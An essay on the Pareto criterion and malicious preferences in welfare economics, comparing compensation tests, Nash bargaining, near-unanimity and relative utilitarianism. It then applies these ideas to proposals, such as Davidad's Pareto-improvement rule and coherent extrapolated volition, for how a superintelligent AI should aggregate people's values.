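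Suppose Ben would get £3 worth of malicious pleasure from mocking Ana's singing in public, and being mocked would be as bad for her as losing £3. If he pays her £3 to put up with it, both are as well off as before. But a criterion that leaves out his malicious pleasure ranks this deal below no deal, because it counts Ben as £3 poorer and Ana as no better off. If the deal also gave each of them a penny, both would prefer it to no deal, but the criterion would still rank it lower because two pennies can't make up for £3. The same method shows that any criterion that ranks one state above another when everyone's utility is the same in both can conflict with what everyone prefers.

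The argument requires a change that would please everyone. If mutual spite makes λ exactly 1 and people care only about goods, no such change exists, so the Pareto principle does not apply. If λ is above 1, the argument works with small losses for everyone instead of small gains.

Leaving out malicious preferences conflicts most starkly with the Pareto principle when people strongly hate each other. If Ana and Ben have spite weights of 2 towards each other, a planner who counts only their self-regarding preferences would let them keep their goods, even though both would rather have all of those goods destroyed.

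The planner could reply that this unanimity gives no reason to act. Ana wants Ben to lose his goods, Ben wants Ana to lose hers, and each accepts their own loss only to make the other lose too. If Harsanyi is right that neither person's malice gives the planner a reason to act, it is hard to see how the two together could. A couple who both want to live by the sea are different, because each would still have a reason to move if the other's wishes didn't count.

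Agreements that rest on mistakes raise a similar problem. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler (2004) give the example of two men who both want to fight a duel because each is confident of winning. Their agreement is a poor reason to let them fight, since they can't both be right. Mori follows the same reasoning in a version of his theorem for people who disagree about probabilities. This version requires society to defer to a person only when everyone agrees on the chances.

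But Ana and Ben are not mistaken about anything. If the planner destroyed their goods, both would get what they wanted. To overrule them, the planner has to claim either that satisfying malice doesn't make a person better off, or that it does but doesn't matter morally. If the planner makes the first claim, he abandons the preference definition of being better off. If he makes the second, he can keep that definition but has to accept that a good society may leave everyone worse off than they could have been.

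Hockett argues that anyone who evaluates societies has to accept standards that don't come from preferences. To construct a social welfare function, a theorist must decide whose preferences to include and how to combine them. People's preferences can't settle this, because we would first have to know whose to consult. He compares such standards to a speed limit, which applies to drivers even if they would prefer to go faster. He concludes that a complete evaluation of society can't satisfy the Pareto principle if "better off" means only that people's preferences are better satisfied. This weakens the objection that excluding malicious preferences introduces a moral judgement where there was none before, though it doesn't prove that those preferences in particular should be excluded.

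The deal about Ana's singing is a harder case for the planner than mutual hatred, because Ana wants only the money and bears Ben no ill will. If the planner forbade the deal, Ana would lose a penny because of Ben's malice. However, the planner can refuse to count Ben's pleasure as a reason for arranging the deal and still allow them to make it themselves.

Laundering also preserves part of the Pareto principle. If a change makes someone's own life better and nobody's worse, as each person judges their own, a weighted sum of self-regarding utilities must rise. A planner who uses such a sum will therefore override a unanimous preference only when satisfying it would make at least one person's own life worse in that person's judgment.

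## Two decisions judged by six standards

Ignoring malicious preferences is one way to loosen the Pareto criterion. Economists and philosophers have proposed several others, which we can compare by applying each to the same two decisions.

In the first decision, ten neighbours can dig a well. Nine of them would gain 2 units of goods each and the tenth would gain 1. The tenth is a misanthrope who loses 0.1 units of utility for each unit the others gain, so his utility would change by 1 − 0.1 × 18 = −0.8.

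In the second decision, a theatre can put on a show that humiliates a man against his will. A thousand spectators would each gain 0.01 from watching, and the man would lose 9.

Most people would probably dig the well and cancel the show. The table shows the results under six standards, assuming that each unit of goods gives its recipient one unit of utility.

| Standard | Dig the well? | Put on the show? |
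|---|---|---|
| Pareto, counting all preferences | No, the misanthrope loses 0.8 | No, the victim loses 9 |
| Compensation test | Yes, a transfer of about 0.73 would be enough | Yes, the spectators gain 10 and could pay 9 |
| Sum of utilities | Yes, the total rises by 17.2 | Yes, the total rises by 1 |
| Near-unanimity (90%) | Yes, 9 of 10 agree | Yes, 1,000 of 1,001 agree |
| Pareto, counting only self-regarding preferences | Yes, everyone has more | No, the victim's own life is worse |
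| Nash bargaining from the status quo | Only if the misanthrope gets a larger share | Only if the victim gets more than 9 |

Only the Pareto criterion limited to self-regarding preferences allows the well as planned and forbids the show. But it requires someone to separate people's preferences about their own lives from their preferences about others, and it can override what everyone wants. The other five standards avoid this by taking preferences as they are.

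### The same veto for the misanthrope and the victim

When all preferences count, the misanthrope can veto the well and the victim can veto the show. Removing the veto would let the neighbours have their well, but it would also remove the victim's protection.

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Tullock defend the veto as a form of protection. They point out in the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* that economists had written a great deal about the costs that private actions impose on others, such as factory smoke, but almost nothing about the costs of collective decisions. In their example, several owners drill into the same pool of oil, and one with modern equipment may want a common limit on drilling but still lose out when the majority sets the quotas. Only a rule of unanimity guarantees that others can't impose such costs on him. In a passage that Brennan and Lomasky quote,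 Buchanan calls this rule "the Wicksellian equivalent of a Pareto move", after the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell.

The criterion is also useful as a minimum standard for agreement, because people who disagree about how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss can all accept a change in which nobody loses. According to Hockett, the criterion is attractive because refusing such a change means giving up a benefit that would leave nobody worse off.

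However, a change can fail to be a Pareto improvement without being bad. The Pareto criterion is an incomplete ranking, and it doesn't rank digging the well against leaving the ground alone, because nine people want the well and the misanthrope doesn't. Buchanan and Tullock note that economists who stop at the Pareto rule don't normally claim that going further is undesirable, but are "simply silent on such matters".

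There are therefore two ways to use the criterion. One is to approve every Pareto improvement, and the other is to approve only Pareto improvements. The sum of utilities is consistent with the first use, because it rises whenever someone gains and nobody loses, but it also favours the well. Only the second use gives the misanthrope a veto. Hockett doubts that a society could recommend anything if it ruled out every change that someone did not want.

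The second use also favours whatever already exists. If the well is already there and the misanthrope wants to fill it in, the nine can veto the change. But if the theatre has been putting on its show every week for years, cancelling it would make each spectator worse off by 0.01, so any one of them could veto the cancellation. The criterion protects the victim only if the baseline is a world without the show.

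### Payments that nobody has to make

Almost every real policy hurts someone. *Welfare economics*, a post on the blog Interfluidity, notes that even the classical case for free trade fails the Pareto test. It quotes John Hicks's warning that so much caution could become an excuse for avoiding live issues, "very conducive to the euthanasia of our science". Hicks and Nicholas Kaldor responded in 1939 with the compensation test, also called the potential Pareto improvement test. According to Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, Hicks didn't recommend that the winners always pay, but he urged reformers to say more explicitly what compensation would be appropriate.

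The well passes easily. Each unit that the nine give the misanthrope raises his utility by 1.1, because he has one more and they have one fewer. A transfer of 0.8/1.1, or about 0.73, therefore makes him indifferent, and each of the nine gives up about 0.08. As in the earlier arithmetic, a large enough transfer would satisfy a misanthrope with any constant spite weight, but no transfer would satisfy a lexical misanthrope.

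The show passes too, although the victim may never receive compensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a dilemma. If the winners pay, everyone gains and the ordinary Pareto criterion is enough. If they don't, it is little comfort to the losers that the winners could have paid. This problem matters much more for the show than for the well, where the uncompensated loser has one more unit of goods than before.

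The test also tends to favour the rich, who can offer more for what they want. A change passes Kaldor's version if the winners could compensate the losers, and Hicks's version if the losers couldn't have paid the winners to give it up. Suppose the victim owns only 5 units and would need 1,000 to accept the show. The show fails Kaldor's version, because the spectators would pay at most 10. But it passes Hicks's version, because the victim can't offer the spectators the 10 units they would want for cancelling it.

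Even Kaldor's version alone can give contradictory results, because a change and its reverse can both pass. Suppose Ana has two apples and Ben has one pear, and each would rather have one of each fruit than two of the same. A change would leave Ana with one apple and Ben with two pears. It passes because Ben could then give Ana a pear. He would have as much as before, and she would have an apple and a pear, which she prefers to two apples. The reverse change also passes because Ana could then give Ben an apple. She would again have one apple, and he would have an apple and a pear, which he prefers to two pears. In 1941, Tibor Scitovsky proposed that a change should have to pass both Kaldor's and Hicks's versions, but the resulting judgements can still form a circle when more than two states are compared.

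Despite these flaws, cost-benefit analysts commonly add up what people would be willing to pay, which is much the same test. More careful versions give different people's money different weights.

If compensation means whatever payment secures a person's agreement, the compensation test is the same as the unanimity test, as *The Rule of Unanimity* points out. But people also have to believe they will be paid. Stiglitz (1998), in *The Private Uses of Public Interests*, describes a case from his time on the US President's Council of Economic Advisers. Public dams were selling electricity far below the market price and often lacked the money to expand. The Council proposed that private firms bid for the right to add capacity and sell the extra power at market prices, while existing customers would keep buying the same amount at the old price.

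The existing customers opposed the plan even though, on paper, nobody would lose. It would have made their subsidy visible, and they feared that a later government would abolish it. No government can bind its successors, so a promise to continue the subsidy wasn't credible. Some customers may also have expected to receive the extra electricity at the subsidised price one day. Compared with the future they expected, the plan would have made them worse off. A change can be a Pareto improvement from today's position but not from the position people think they are entitled to.

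### Bargaining with a misanthrope

If the neighbours need everyone's consent, the misanthrope may hold out for more than the 0.73 that would make him indifferent. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to predict or choose a bargain. His solution is the bargain that maximizes the product of everyone's gains, with each gain measured from what that person would have without an agreement. This doesn't require comparing people's utilities. Multiplying the misanthrope's utility by a hundred makes the product a hundred times larger for every possible bargain, so the same bargain remains the best.

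Let T be the total that the nine pay the misanthrope. Each of them gains 2 − T/9 and he gains 1.1T − 0.8, so the product is

(1.1T − 0.8) · (2 − T/9)⁹.

Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

1.1 · (2 − T/9) = 1.1T − 0.8,

so T is about 2.45. The misanthrope ends up with about 3.45 units and each of the others with about 1.73.

If he had cared only about his own share, all ten would have received 1.9 units. Because of his hostility he gets 1.55 more, just enough to offset his annoyance at the others' gains and leave him as satisfied as if he had never minded them. The extra units come entirely from his neighbours' shares. With a spite weight of 1, he would get 10.45 of the 19 units and each neighbour would get 0.95.

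Buchanan and Tullock note that people who bargain have a reason to hide their true preferences to get a larger share. A self-regarding neighbour who could convince the others that he hated them would get the same 3.45 units as a hostile one, without enduring any annoyance.

The misanthrope's reward depends on his power to block the well. Suppose the other nine could dig it without him, gaining the same 18 units between them and leaving him with nothing. Without an agreement, his utility would then fall by 1.8. All ten would be bargaining only over the one extra unit the well would produce if he joined in. By the same calculation, he would get about 0.18 units and each of the others about 2.09.

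Bargaining also gives the victim of the show a real veto. The spectators would have to pay him slightly more than 9, and each person, including him, would gain about 0.001. This assumes the spectators would enjoy the show as much if he had agreed to it. If they enjoy it partly because he is there against his will, a bargain may be impossible.

### Ignoring the last few objections

A rule of near-unanimity would stop one person from using a veto to extract concessions from everyone else. Buchanan and Tullock argue that agreement becomes much easier to reach as soon as a rule requires slightly less than everybody's consent. Each person can threaten to block the whole project when everyone must agree, but if a few people can be left out, anybody who asks for too much risks being replaced by someone who asks for less. They mention towns where it takes the owners of 20% of the affected properties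 to object to an exception from the planning rules, so a single hostile neighbour can't do it.

Stiglitz wrote about similar cases, which he called "near-Pareto improvements" because they hurt only a small, narrowly defined group. A more efficient legal system, for example, might hurt lawyers. He thought such changes should surely go ahead, but found that benefiting "almost everyone" was rarely enough in Washington. Even government bonds that protected savers from inflation met long resistance. The Treasury had asked bond traders for advice, and they considered similar British bonds a failure because people kept them for retirement instead of trading them, which earned the traders no commission.

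A rule that ignores small minorities could override the spiteful neighbour and the trader protecting his commissions, but it could also override the victim of the show. Near-unanimity protects the victim less than the misanthrope, because 99.9% of the people affected want the show and only 90% want the well. A rule requiring 95% would block the well and allow the show. Lowering the threshold until the well passes can't help the victim, since the rule depends on how many people object and not on how much they lose. It may not help the neighbours much either if hostility is common. If the share of people who objected to others' gains matched the 13% of Slovak adults who destroyed a harmless stranger's money, even a 90% rule would be too strict.

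Buchanan and Tullock defend such rules with an argument that still relies on unanimity. They imagine people choosing a voting rule before they know which side they will be on in later votes. Everyone might agree to give up their veto, because they expect to lose less from occasionally being outvoted than they gain by avoiding prolonged bargaining.

This works only if people end up in the minority more or less at random. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 1,001 people at the show would expect to gain about 0.001 from it, and might accept it if he didn't mind the risk. But if the theatre always picks its victims from the same unpopular group, members of that group have no reason to agree to the rule.

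### Measuring how far each person's values are satisfied

Summing utilities takes the size of losses into account, but as Robbins argued, there is no obvious scale for comparing one person's loss with another's gain. Relative utilitarianism provides a scale by scoring each person's worst possible outcome 0 and their best 1, and it ranks states by the total of everyone's scores. We can then ask how far each person is from their best outcome, not only whether anyone is worse off.

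Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, explain how to find the scores in between. If Ana is indifferent between getting tea for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of her best outcome and a 30% chance of her worst, tea scores 0.7. They then require society to be indifferent between two options if two people have opposite preferences of equal strength on this scale and nobody else has a preference. Together with the Pareto principle and standard assumptions about risk, this leads to relative utilitarianism. They acknowledge that comparing people in this way is an ethical assumption. It treats everybody as equally capable of well-being, even if they aren't.

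The result under relative utilitarianism depends heavily on which outcomes set the ends of the scale. If the only options are to hold the show or cancel it, each spectator scores 1 with the show and 0 without it, while the victim scores 0 with it and 1 without it. Relative utilitarianism then amounts to majority voting, and the show wins by 1,000 to 1, although the victim's loss is 900 times as large as any spectator's gain.

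*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* distinguishes such *narrow* scales, set separately for each decision, from *broad* ones that cover all the decisions people might face. It favors broad scales, partly because narrow ones can lead to choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. Suppose that everyone's own goods, including the money value of their comfort and dignity, can range from 0 to 100. The spectators' gains now total 0.1 and the victim's loss is 0.09, so the show still wins, but only slightly.

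A misanthrope's scale, from his worst outcome to his best, is longer than other people's. A self-regarding neighbour's scale is 100 units long. The misanthrope's is 190, because his best outcome is to have 100 while the nine others have nothing, and his worst is to have nothing while they have 100 each, which bothers him as much as losing 90. A unit of goods moves him 1/190 of the way along his scale, compared with 1/100 for anyone else, so his own needs count for about half as much as theirs. Among a thousand other people, his scale would be 10,100 units long, and his toothache would count for about a hundredth as much as anyone else's.

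He has a veto under the Pareto criterion, but here his vote can never change the total by more than 1, and with nine neighbours, nearly half of that range depends on their lives. His resentment therefore hardly affects the decision about the well, which raises the others' scores by 0.18 in total and lowers his by about 0.004. But the method treats caring about others the same way as hating them. An altruist with a weight of −0.1 has an equally long scale, so his toothache counts for less as well.

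A lexical misanthrope has no such scale. He would reject any gamble with the slightest risk of others becoming richer, however good its other possible outcome, so no probability would make him indifferent between that gamble and a safe middle outcome.

An outcome that nobody intends to choose can also change the ranking. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, accept this as unavoidable, because we can't measure how strongly a person prefers one option to another from their preferences alone without comparing both options with others. One odd consequence is that if the theatre could also put on a far crueller show, and this doubled the length of the victim's scale, his loss from the original show would count for half as much.

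*Statistical normalization methods* tentatively recommends giving everyone's utilities the same variance instead. Variance measures how widely utilities are spread across all outcomes, not just the two extremes. This scale treats the misanthrope better if other people's fortunes vary independently, because their ups and downs partly cancel out. A unit of his own goods then counts for about 96% as much as anyone else's when there are nine others, and about 30% when there are a thousand. If the thousand prosper and suffer together, nothing cancels out and the figure falls back to about 1%.

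*Fair Utilitarianism* discusses several other ways of comparing people's utilities and notes that they are disputed. Harsanyi, for example, suggested that people imagine living other people's lives with those people's preferences. His method assumes that everyone who did this would reach the same comparisons.

We can make a decision without settling every dispute. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, develop rankings for societies whose members disagree about how much inequality matters, as they might during a pandemic. One state ranks above another only if it is better according to every view in a given set. Such a ranking still leaves some pairs of states unranked, but it can leave fewer than the Pareto criterion does.

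Suppose that everyone in both decisions starts with a utility of 10, and that utilities are comparable between people. One judge adds up utilities, and another adds up their logarithms, which gives more weight to those who have least. Both approve of the well, since the second judge counts the nine neighbours' gains as 1.64 and the misanthrope's loss as 0.08. Only the first approves of the show, because the second counts the spectators' gains as 1.00 and the victim's loss as 2.30. If a ranking requires both judges to agree, the well therefore counts as an improvement even without the misanthrope's consent, and the show is unranked.

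## A proposal that an AI make only Pareto improvements

Some AI researchers have considered using the Pareto criterion to limit what a very powerful AI may do. David Dalrymple, who writes as Davidad, proposed that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) should choose only among Pareto improvements on a world without superintelligence. A randomly chosen person would decide which of these the AI carried out.

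The limit protects everyone else from the winner of the draw. A religious fanatic who won might want the AI to torture heretics, but this would leave them worse off than if nobody had built the AI, so he couldn't choose it. Thomas Cederborg, who writes about the dangers of giving an AI the wrong goal, argued that the winner would have nothing to choose from, because among billions of people, somebody would object to anything the AI did.

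### A lottery that rewards ill will

Davidad's limit would correct a flaw in an earlier idea. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI act on people's *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), roughly what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing the diamond is in box B. An AI that acted on Fred's volition would give him box B.

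People might still disagree after all this reflection, so Yudkowsky later suggested a parliament in which each person has a delegate. The delegates bargain assuming that a lottery will settle the vote. Even a small minority then has some chance of winning, which gives the majority a reason to compromise.

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg argues that this parliament would give the most power to the people who most want to hurt others. His example is Bill, who believes that everyone else deserves to suffer. The other delegates will make concessions to stop Bill from voting for that, and the worse the suffering he wants, the more they will concede.

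Yudkowsky accepted the criticism in 2023 and gave a numerical example. Suppose 1% of people want to create hell for everybody else, and hell is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. If the best future scores 1 and an empty future scores 0, the lottery gives an ordinary person a 99% chance of 1 and a 1% chance of −100, for an average of −0.01. Ordinary people would therefore let the 1% have the entire future in exchange for not creating hell, because getting nothing, which scores 0, is better than the lottery.

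A later commenter replied that the danger may be smaller, because minds designed for happiness might not be able to suffer more intensely than they can enjoy. If hell were only as bad as the best future is good, the lottery would be worth 0.98, and the 1% could demand only about a fiftieth of the future's value.

Removing the lottery would take away Bill's advantage but create a different problem. Suppose 51% of people agree about everything and would slightly prefer the other 49% to suffer. If the majority always wins, the 49% will suffer, no matter how much more they care about the outcome than the majority does.

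Adding up everyone's utilities can give even more power to a single person. Cederborg considers the scale from the last section, which gives everyone's utilities the same variance. Suppose there are 10²⁴ possible futures, and one man rates a single future at 1 and all the others at 0. The standard deviation of his ratings is about 10⁻¹², so after rescaling, his favourite future is a trillion units better for him than any other. For an ordinary person who finds half the futures good and half bad, the difference between a good future and a bad one is only 2 units. If his favourite future is bad for eight billion such people, they lose 16 billion units in total, so the sum still favours it.

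### Two people who object to everything

Davidad's rule would stop Bill from threatening anyone, because nobody could vote to make others suffer. But Cederborg imagines two men, Gregg and Jeff, who would leave the AI with no permissible action. Both believe that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics, and neither will tolerate one that neglects this duty, even in exchange for more influence over the far future. They belong to different religions and disagree about who is a heretic, but between them they condemn everybody, including each other. So at least one of them objects if the AI makes anyone's life better, and the victim objects if it punishes someone.

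Gregg and Jeff are close to lexical misanthropes, although each may wish his own fellow believers well. If there were only one such man, the AI could still give more to him alone, but here each man objects to gifts to the other.

Even a far worse starting point doesn't guarantee room for Pareto improvements, because the same two men could block them. In another of Cederborg's examples, the baseline is a world in which the AI makes everyone feel as if they are on fire. Nobody would choose this baseline, but relieving anybody's pain would offend Gregg or Jeff, so it wouldn't be a Pareto improvement.

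Economists can usually ignore people like Gregg and Jeff. If someone objects that a reform isn't a Pareto improvement because it would benefit heretics whom others want to see in hell, an economist can answer that economic policy isn't meant to satisfy such wishes. Cederborg thinks this is harmless in a debate about taxes, where the fanatics have no veto. But an AI that applied the criterion literally would give them a veto. Even economists who allowed for malevolence, such as Dufwenberg and colleagues, made assumptions that exclude such extreme cases.

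### Nine heretics, one fanatic and twenty cakes

A commenter answered Cederborg with a case in which a fanatic and his enemies can all gain. Nine heretics and one fanatic have one cake each. There are two buttons, one that produces cakes and works twenty times, and one that produces torture. Each heretic's utility is the cakes he gets minus the torture he suffers. The fanatic's utility is the cakes he gets, plus the torture the heretics suffer, minus the cakes they get.

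Suppose the fanatic gets eleven of the twenty new cakes and each heretic gets one. The fanatic gains 11 from his own cakes and loses 9 from the heretics' cakes, so he is better off by 2. Each heretic is better off by 1, and nobody is tortured. The commenter concedes that this isn't especially fair, but considers it better than what the parliament would do without Davidad's limit.

The commenter expects that, in general, Pareto improvements exist as long as the possible gains outweigh people's desire to hurt each other, and cites as evidence that fanatics and heretics already trade. But trade requires only the consent of the people who take part. A fanatical baker may sell bread to heretics while a stricter fanatic down the road objects to the sale, and under Davidad's rule the stricter fanatic would also have a veto.

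Even in the cake example, a little more hostility would rule out a Pareto improvement. The fanatic has a spite weight of 1, so he needs at least half of the new cakes to be no worse off. Suppose one of the heretics is instead a second fanatic with the same preferences, who regards the first as a heretic. Each fanatic then needs at least as many cakes as the other fanatic and the eight heretics get combined. That can happen only if the heretics get nothing and the fanatics get ten each, which leaves the fanatics exactly as satisfied as before. The new cakes could compensate either fanatic alone, but no division of them compensates both and makes anybody better off.

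The main disagreement, however, is about whether anyone is so hostile that nothing could compensate them. The fanatic in the cake example would give up one unit of heretics' torture for one cake, but no number of cakes would satisfy Gregg or Jeff. An AI may be able to find a Pareto improvement if everybody resembles the fanatic, but it can't if the population includes two people like Gregg and Jeff.

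The commenter also mentions mixed survey evidence. More than 20% of respondents agreed that they would take a punch to make sure that someone they disliked received two. This implies a spite weight of at least 0.5, but it also suggests that they weigh their own pain against the other person's. More than 16% said that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. Respondents could say this without suffering anything, so it may not show that they would accept unlimited harm to themselves in order to hurt others.

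### Bob, who rejects the AI itself

In a second version of the objection, one person cares about who is in charge rather than how much others have. Bob thinks a world whose fate depends on an unethical AI is worse than a world without the AI, no matter what he gets from it. He also thinks a powerful AI is unethical if it lets heretics go unpunished. Dave is a heretic who strongly objects to punishment. Compared with a world without the AI, Dave is worse off if the AI punishes him, and Bob is worse off if it doesn't.

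Cederborg argues that Bob's morality consists of ordinary attitudes. Many people would condemn a firefighter who ignored a burning house, or a witness to a serious crime who could safely have called the police but didn't. Many say that heretics deserve hell, and some presumably believe it. People also commonly care about who holds power, as well as what they do with it.

This shows that Bob is imaginable, but not that there are many people like him. He must hold all of these attitudes at once, so firmly that no benefit can outweigh them. Someone may despise the negligent firefighter and still be glad to live in a town with a fire brigade. But Bob doesn't have to be typical for Cederborg's argument to work, because the rule gives everyone a veto.

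The commenter argued that heretics already go unpunished, so an AI that left them alone wouldn't make things worse in that respect. The commenter added that Bob wouldn't object to such an AI if there were no heretics, which suggested that he cares about punishing them and not about the AI. The commenter also proposed that the AI could dismantle itself after making the cakes, but realised that this wouldn't satisfy Bob if he cares about the whole of history and not just how it ends. Cederborg replied that heretics go unpunished in both worlds, but only one has an unethical AI deciding its fate, and Bob objects to that for its own sake.

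The commenter put the chance that people like Bob would rule out all Pareto improvements at 20%, which seemed high enough to justify more research. There were three reasons for thinking it unlikely, with credences that the commenter described as neither stable nor precise:

- Bob's beliefs might not survive extrapolation (20%).
- Some Pareto improvements might not conflict with his beliefs (50%). For example, the delegates could create an AI that was unable to punish Dave and so had no duty to do so.
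- The delegates, who would know everything and have all the time they wanted, might find a solution that nobody has thought of (80%).

If these possibilities were independent, the chance that all three would fail would be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 8%. The commenter's estimate of 20% is higher, which would make sense if whatever made one fail would probably make the others fail too.

Cederborg answered that creating an AI that can't punish Dave is another way of letting Dave escape punishment, so Bob would object to that as well. He also didn't think a more intelligent AI would help. If Bob demands something that Dave refuses, a cleverer AI will only be more certain that nothing satisfies both. The delegates couldn't interpret the rule loosely either, because it determines their options before they start to bargain. If they could, the fanatics' delegates would do the same, and Dave would lose the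 protection the rule was supposed to give him.

### Changing the baseline

The commenter eventually agreed that Bob's objection works when the baseline is a world without superintelligence. Bob would consider himself worse off if the AI made a single cake, or even if it existed and did nothing. The AI would therefore have no permissible action and would stay idle.

The commenter then proposed changing the baseline to what would happen if the AI existed but did nothing. Even if building the AI was a moral mistake, the mistake has already happened in that baseline, so Bob can no longer use it to reject every proposal. Cederborg replied with the example of another man, Bob2, who shares Bob's morality but doesn't consider something a person if it never acts. Bob2 doesn't mind an idle AI, but he objects as soon as it does anything without punishing Dave.

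The commenter found Bob2 less convincing than Bob. An AI might be able to reach septillions of stars, which should allow a great many Pareto improvements unless some people's demands are pathological, as Gregg's and Jeff's are. The new baseline also makes refusal harder to justify. If the AI stays idle, its makers or their rivals will probably try something else, and Bob2 has to prefer the result of that to anything the first AI could offer. This might change the mind of someone who is merely stubborn, but not of someone who would rather have the world destroyed than let the wrong side win.

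The commenter also suggested ignoring malicious preferences when checking for Pareto improvements. People could then no longer reject a change because it made Dave happier, but they could still reject one because they couldn't stand the sound of him cracking his knuckles.

Cederborg replied that people can block each other without malice. He imagines Intef and Ahmose, who follow ancient Egyptian religion as it was in different periods. Builders once took the stones of an older temple to make a newer one, which later fell into ruin too. Intef thinks that anyone who can use the stones to rebuild the older temple must do so, and Ahmose thinks the same about the newer one. Each refuses to accept an AI that fails in what he sees as its duty. Neither wishes anyone harm, so ignoring malice doesn't remove either objection.

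Ignoring people's opinions of the AI as well might not be enough. Suppose that if the AI stays idle, somebody else's AI will kill everyone and destroy the stones. Intef and Ahmose might both see this as an accident, like an earthquake, and prefer it to someone deliberately putting the stones to the wrong use. Cederborg's argument requires only one such person on each side, though he admits that very few people would let everyone die over a temple.

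### Ignoring the people nobody can bribe

An AI could disregard anyone who refuses every offer and seek everyone else's agreement. Cederborg predicts that the people who can only just be bribed would then have the most influence. The earlier arithmetic supports him with respect to goods. If the AI ignored the lexical misanthropes but still needed the consent of a man with a spite weight of 1,000, that man would get nearly all the goods.

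Cederborg expects that the bribes would mostly concern how other people have to live. In one of his examples, the AI has to satisfy only two people: a fanatic who considers half of humanity to be heretics and wants them to suffer, and an altruist who wants people's lives to be as good as possible on average. Suppose a change makes each heretic worse off by 10 and everyone else better off by 20. The average rises by 5, so the altruist accepts, and the fanatic welcomes the harm to the heretics. Since both prefer the change and the heretics have no say, it counts as a Pareto improvement.

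Cederborg thinks many of the people left out would find such a future worse than extinction. People whose consent the AI needs are safer, because they can't end up worse off than under the baseline. But this protects them little if the baseline is terrible. If everyone would die without the AI, a heretic who preferred a miserable life to death might have to accept one.

### A say over other people's wishes

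Cederborg suggests that each person should have meaningful influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts. He calls this Self Preference Adoption Decision Influence (SPADI). One possible rule would count a preference about Dave only if it expresses concern for his well-being or he approves of counting it. Gregg could still want the AI to punish Dave, but that preference would have no effect without Dave's permission.

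An AI that simply does what a group wants can't also give each member a say over the others' preferences about that member. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* illustrates this with a man named Dave, who likes cracking his knuckles and wants to go on liking it. Everyone else wants the AI to change him so that he stops enjoying it. This is their only disagreement, and nobody has views about autonomy or obeying the group. An AI that did what the group wanted would change Dave, while one that gave him a say over such preferences would leave him alone.

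The idea resembles Mori's principle of individual sovereignty, which requires society to defer to Dave when a choice affects only his own life. Cederborg's rule is more flexible, because Dave can allow other people's wishes about him to count. If he wants his friends to have a say in whether he gives up smoking, the AI can take their wishes into account.

But the rule would also exclude some wishes that many people consider legitimate, such as the widow's wish that her husband's killer spend twenty years in prison, because the killer is unlikely to approve of counting it. The exception for concern about well-being could also admit wishes that the rule is meant to exclude. An inquisitor may sincerely believe that pain will save Dave's soul, and somebody would have to decide whether this counts as concern.

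It is also hard to tell which preferences are about Dave. Bob says he objects to an unethical AI, but he considers it unethical because it spares people like Dave. Cederborg uses this point to argue that the AI can't make Dave safe by deleting a list of hostile preferences. But applying his own rule would require recognising Bob's objection as partly a preference about Dave.

Cederborg acknowledges that there would be many borderline cases, and he claims only that SPADI is necessary for an AI of this kind to be safe, not that it is sufficient. SPADI alone wouldn't make Davidad's proposal work, because Intef's and Ahmose's wishes are about stones. Dave's consent has no bearing on those wishes, so the two men could still veto everything.

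### Does malice survive reflection?

These vetoes would matter less if nobody remained malicious after enough reflection. David Althaus doubts that this would happen. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, he worries about ideological fanaticism and malevolent personality traits such as sadism. Fanatical ideologies forbid their followers to question them, so a fanatic may refuse the reflection that might change his mind. Some people with sadistic urges would get rid of them if they could, but others approve of their urges and regard empathy as weakness.

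Althaus adds that such people are harder to trade with than selfish ones. Suppose a company's owner uses a cheap method that happens to cause suffering. If he cares only about profit, altruists can pay him to use a slightly more expensive one. But if he wants the suffering for its own sake, they have to compensate him for losing something he values.

The 2026 post *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* is more optimistic. It argues that dictators do many of their worst deeds to stay in power, and that they have friends, people they love, and a sense of beauty much like everyone else's. A dictator who had nothing to fear and unlimited time to reflect would probably want a world full of flourishing people. He might keep thousands of enemies in torment forever, which the post admits would be bad. But he would do more good than harm unless he also created vast numbers of new victims,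 which few people would want to do.

Several commenters disagreed. One suggested that a believer who wants sinners in hell because God wills it might still want this after losing his faith, because it has become his idea of a just world. The same commenter thought many people enjoy having someone to be cruel to and might still endorse this on reflection. The post's author replied that they were more than 90% confident about Putin in particular, but less sure how common such traits are in general. In May 2026, a commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a reply to the post, guessed that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy when they are under no pressure.

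Davidad's proposal could fail even if most people would turn out well. If reflection removed malice from 99.99% of eight billion people, 800,000 would still have it. The proposal could also fail even if each person's ideal future would contain more good than bad. A future with a few thousand people in permanent torment might be good on the whole, but it wouldn't be a Pareto improvement, because those people would be worse off.

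If reflection didn't remove Bob's hostility, the AI's designers could define extrapolation so that it did. Cederborg warns against this because the result would no longer be what Bob would want after honest reflection, and because a procedure that rewrites Bob's values might affect everyone else's in unexpected ways. Cederborg prefers to extrapolate Bob honestly and give Dave a say over the preferences that concern Dave.

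### Separate worlds

Some apparent malice may be easy to satisfy without harming anyone. One commenter on the Putin post suggests that a sadist wants the pleasure of having power over others, and would lose interest in that power if it stopped feeling good. If so, an AI could give him a convincing simulation with no conscious victims.

In 2019, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed a more general version of this idea, in which a superintelligence could give each person a personal universe, a simulated world that fits their own values. If Ana wants to live among mountains and Ben wants to live by the sea, neither has to compromise. The AI could satisfy each person separately, so it would no longer need to combine everyone's preferences into a single plan.

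This works for people who care only about their own surroundings or are content with an illusion, but not for those who care about real people elsewhere. Cederborg describes a man, George, who wants heretics to suffer, not merely to believe that they do. A simulation of their suffering wouldn't satisfy him. Kind wishes can cause the same problem. A mother may want to live near her son, who would rather live far away, and a simulated son might not console her.

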